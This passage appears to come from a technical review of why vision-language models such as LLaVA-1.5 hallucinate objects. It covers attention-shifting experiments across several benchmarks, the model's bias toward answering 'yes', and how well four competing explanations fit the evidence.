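They used yes/no questions, on which LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" too often. They also moved attention from one part of the input to just one other part, to find out where the extra attention helped most. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attention moved | HallusionBench | NaturalBench | Winoground | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
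| None | 45.6 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 79.0 |
| System prompt to image | 51.5 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 66.4 |
| System prompt to question | 58.0 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Question to image | 47.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 | 78.2 |

On every benchmark except MME, moving attention from the system prompt to the question helped at least as much as moving it to the image. A shortage of image attention can't explain this. Removing the system prompt's contribution without reassigning its weight had little effect, which fits the system prompt's role as an attention sink.

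However, much of the improvement comes from answering "no" more often. On HallusionBench, the correct answer is "yes" for 42% of the questions, but LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 90% of them. After attention moved from the system prompt to the question, it said "yes" to 39%. If a model ignored the image and guessed "yes" at these two rates, its accuracy would rise from about 44% to 52%, so this change accounts for roughly 8 of the 12 points gained. The rest seems to reflect better answers, since the share of question pairs with both answers correct rose from 9.8% to 23.3%.

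The same tendency may explain the failure on MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely. Chan and colleagues suggest instead that attention to the system prompt makes the model more likely to rely on a coarse impression of the input, which is enough for many MME questions but not for questions about details.

The results are mixed for questions about whether an object is present. Dividing the system prompt's attention between image and question raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.4% on BEAF, which uses photographs with objects digitally removed. On POPE, it raised accuracy only from 86.9% to 87.2%, while doubling image attention gave 87.7%. The experiments are weak evidence about captions, because Chan and colleagues found that the changes affected yes/no answers much more than other kinds of output.

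### How the evidence fits the four explanations

An object's position in the caption explains most of the link between low image attention and hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. Hallucinated objects get less image attention than real ones overall, but the difference largely disappears when comparing first mentions at the same point in a caption. Position may explain less in newer models, where SVAR still detects hallucinations somewhat better than position alone.

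The strongest evidence for distraction concerns the length of the earlier text. Merging earlier tokens raises image attention and reduces hallucination, but replacing earlier sentences with unrelated text of similar length hardly changes SVAR. Earlier errors therefore don't seem to draw much more attention away from the image than other text does. They could still cause new errors directly, as false statements in prompts do. To test this in captions, researchers could correct a false object in a half-finished caption without changing its length, then measure image attention and the errors that follow.

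A strong language prior is consistent with text inertia, the errors that survive masking, and the benefit of weakening the text part of an attention head. But these findings mainly link the prior to the error, not to low attention. The counting experiments are the best evidence that the prior is linked to both, but they used false numbers in the prompt rather than associations the model had learned in training.

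Weak image attention is the least well supported explanation for individual false objects. The experiments that blocked image tokens in the middle layers showed that a severe shortage of visual information causes mistakes, but there is no evidence that the natural differences in attention are large enough to do so. Researchers could test this by lowering image attention just before a model names a real object and checking whether it names a false one instead. The reduction would have to be no larger than the usual difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects.

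The masking results also suggest that a model can hallucinate by attending to an ambiguous patch and misreading it, a cause that none of the four explanations includes. More attention to that patch could make the error more likely.
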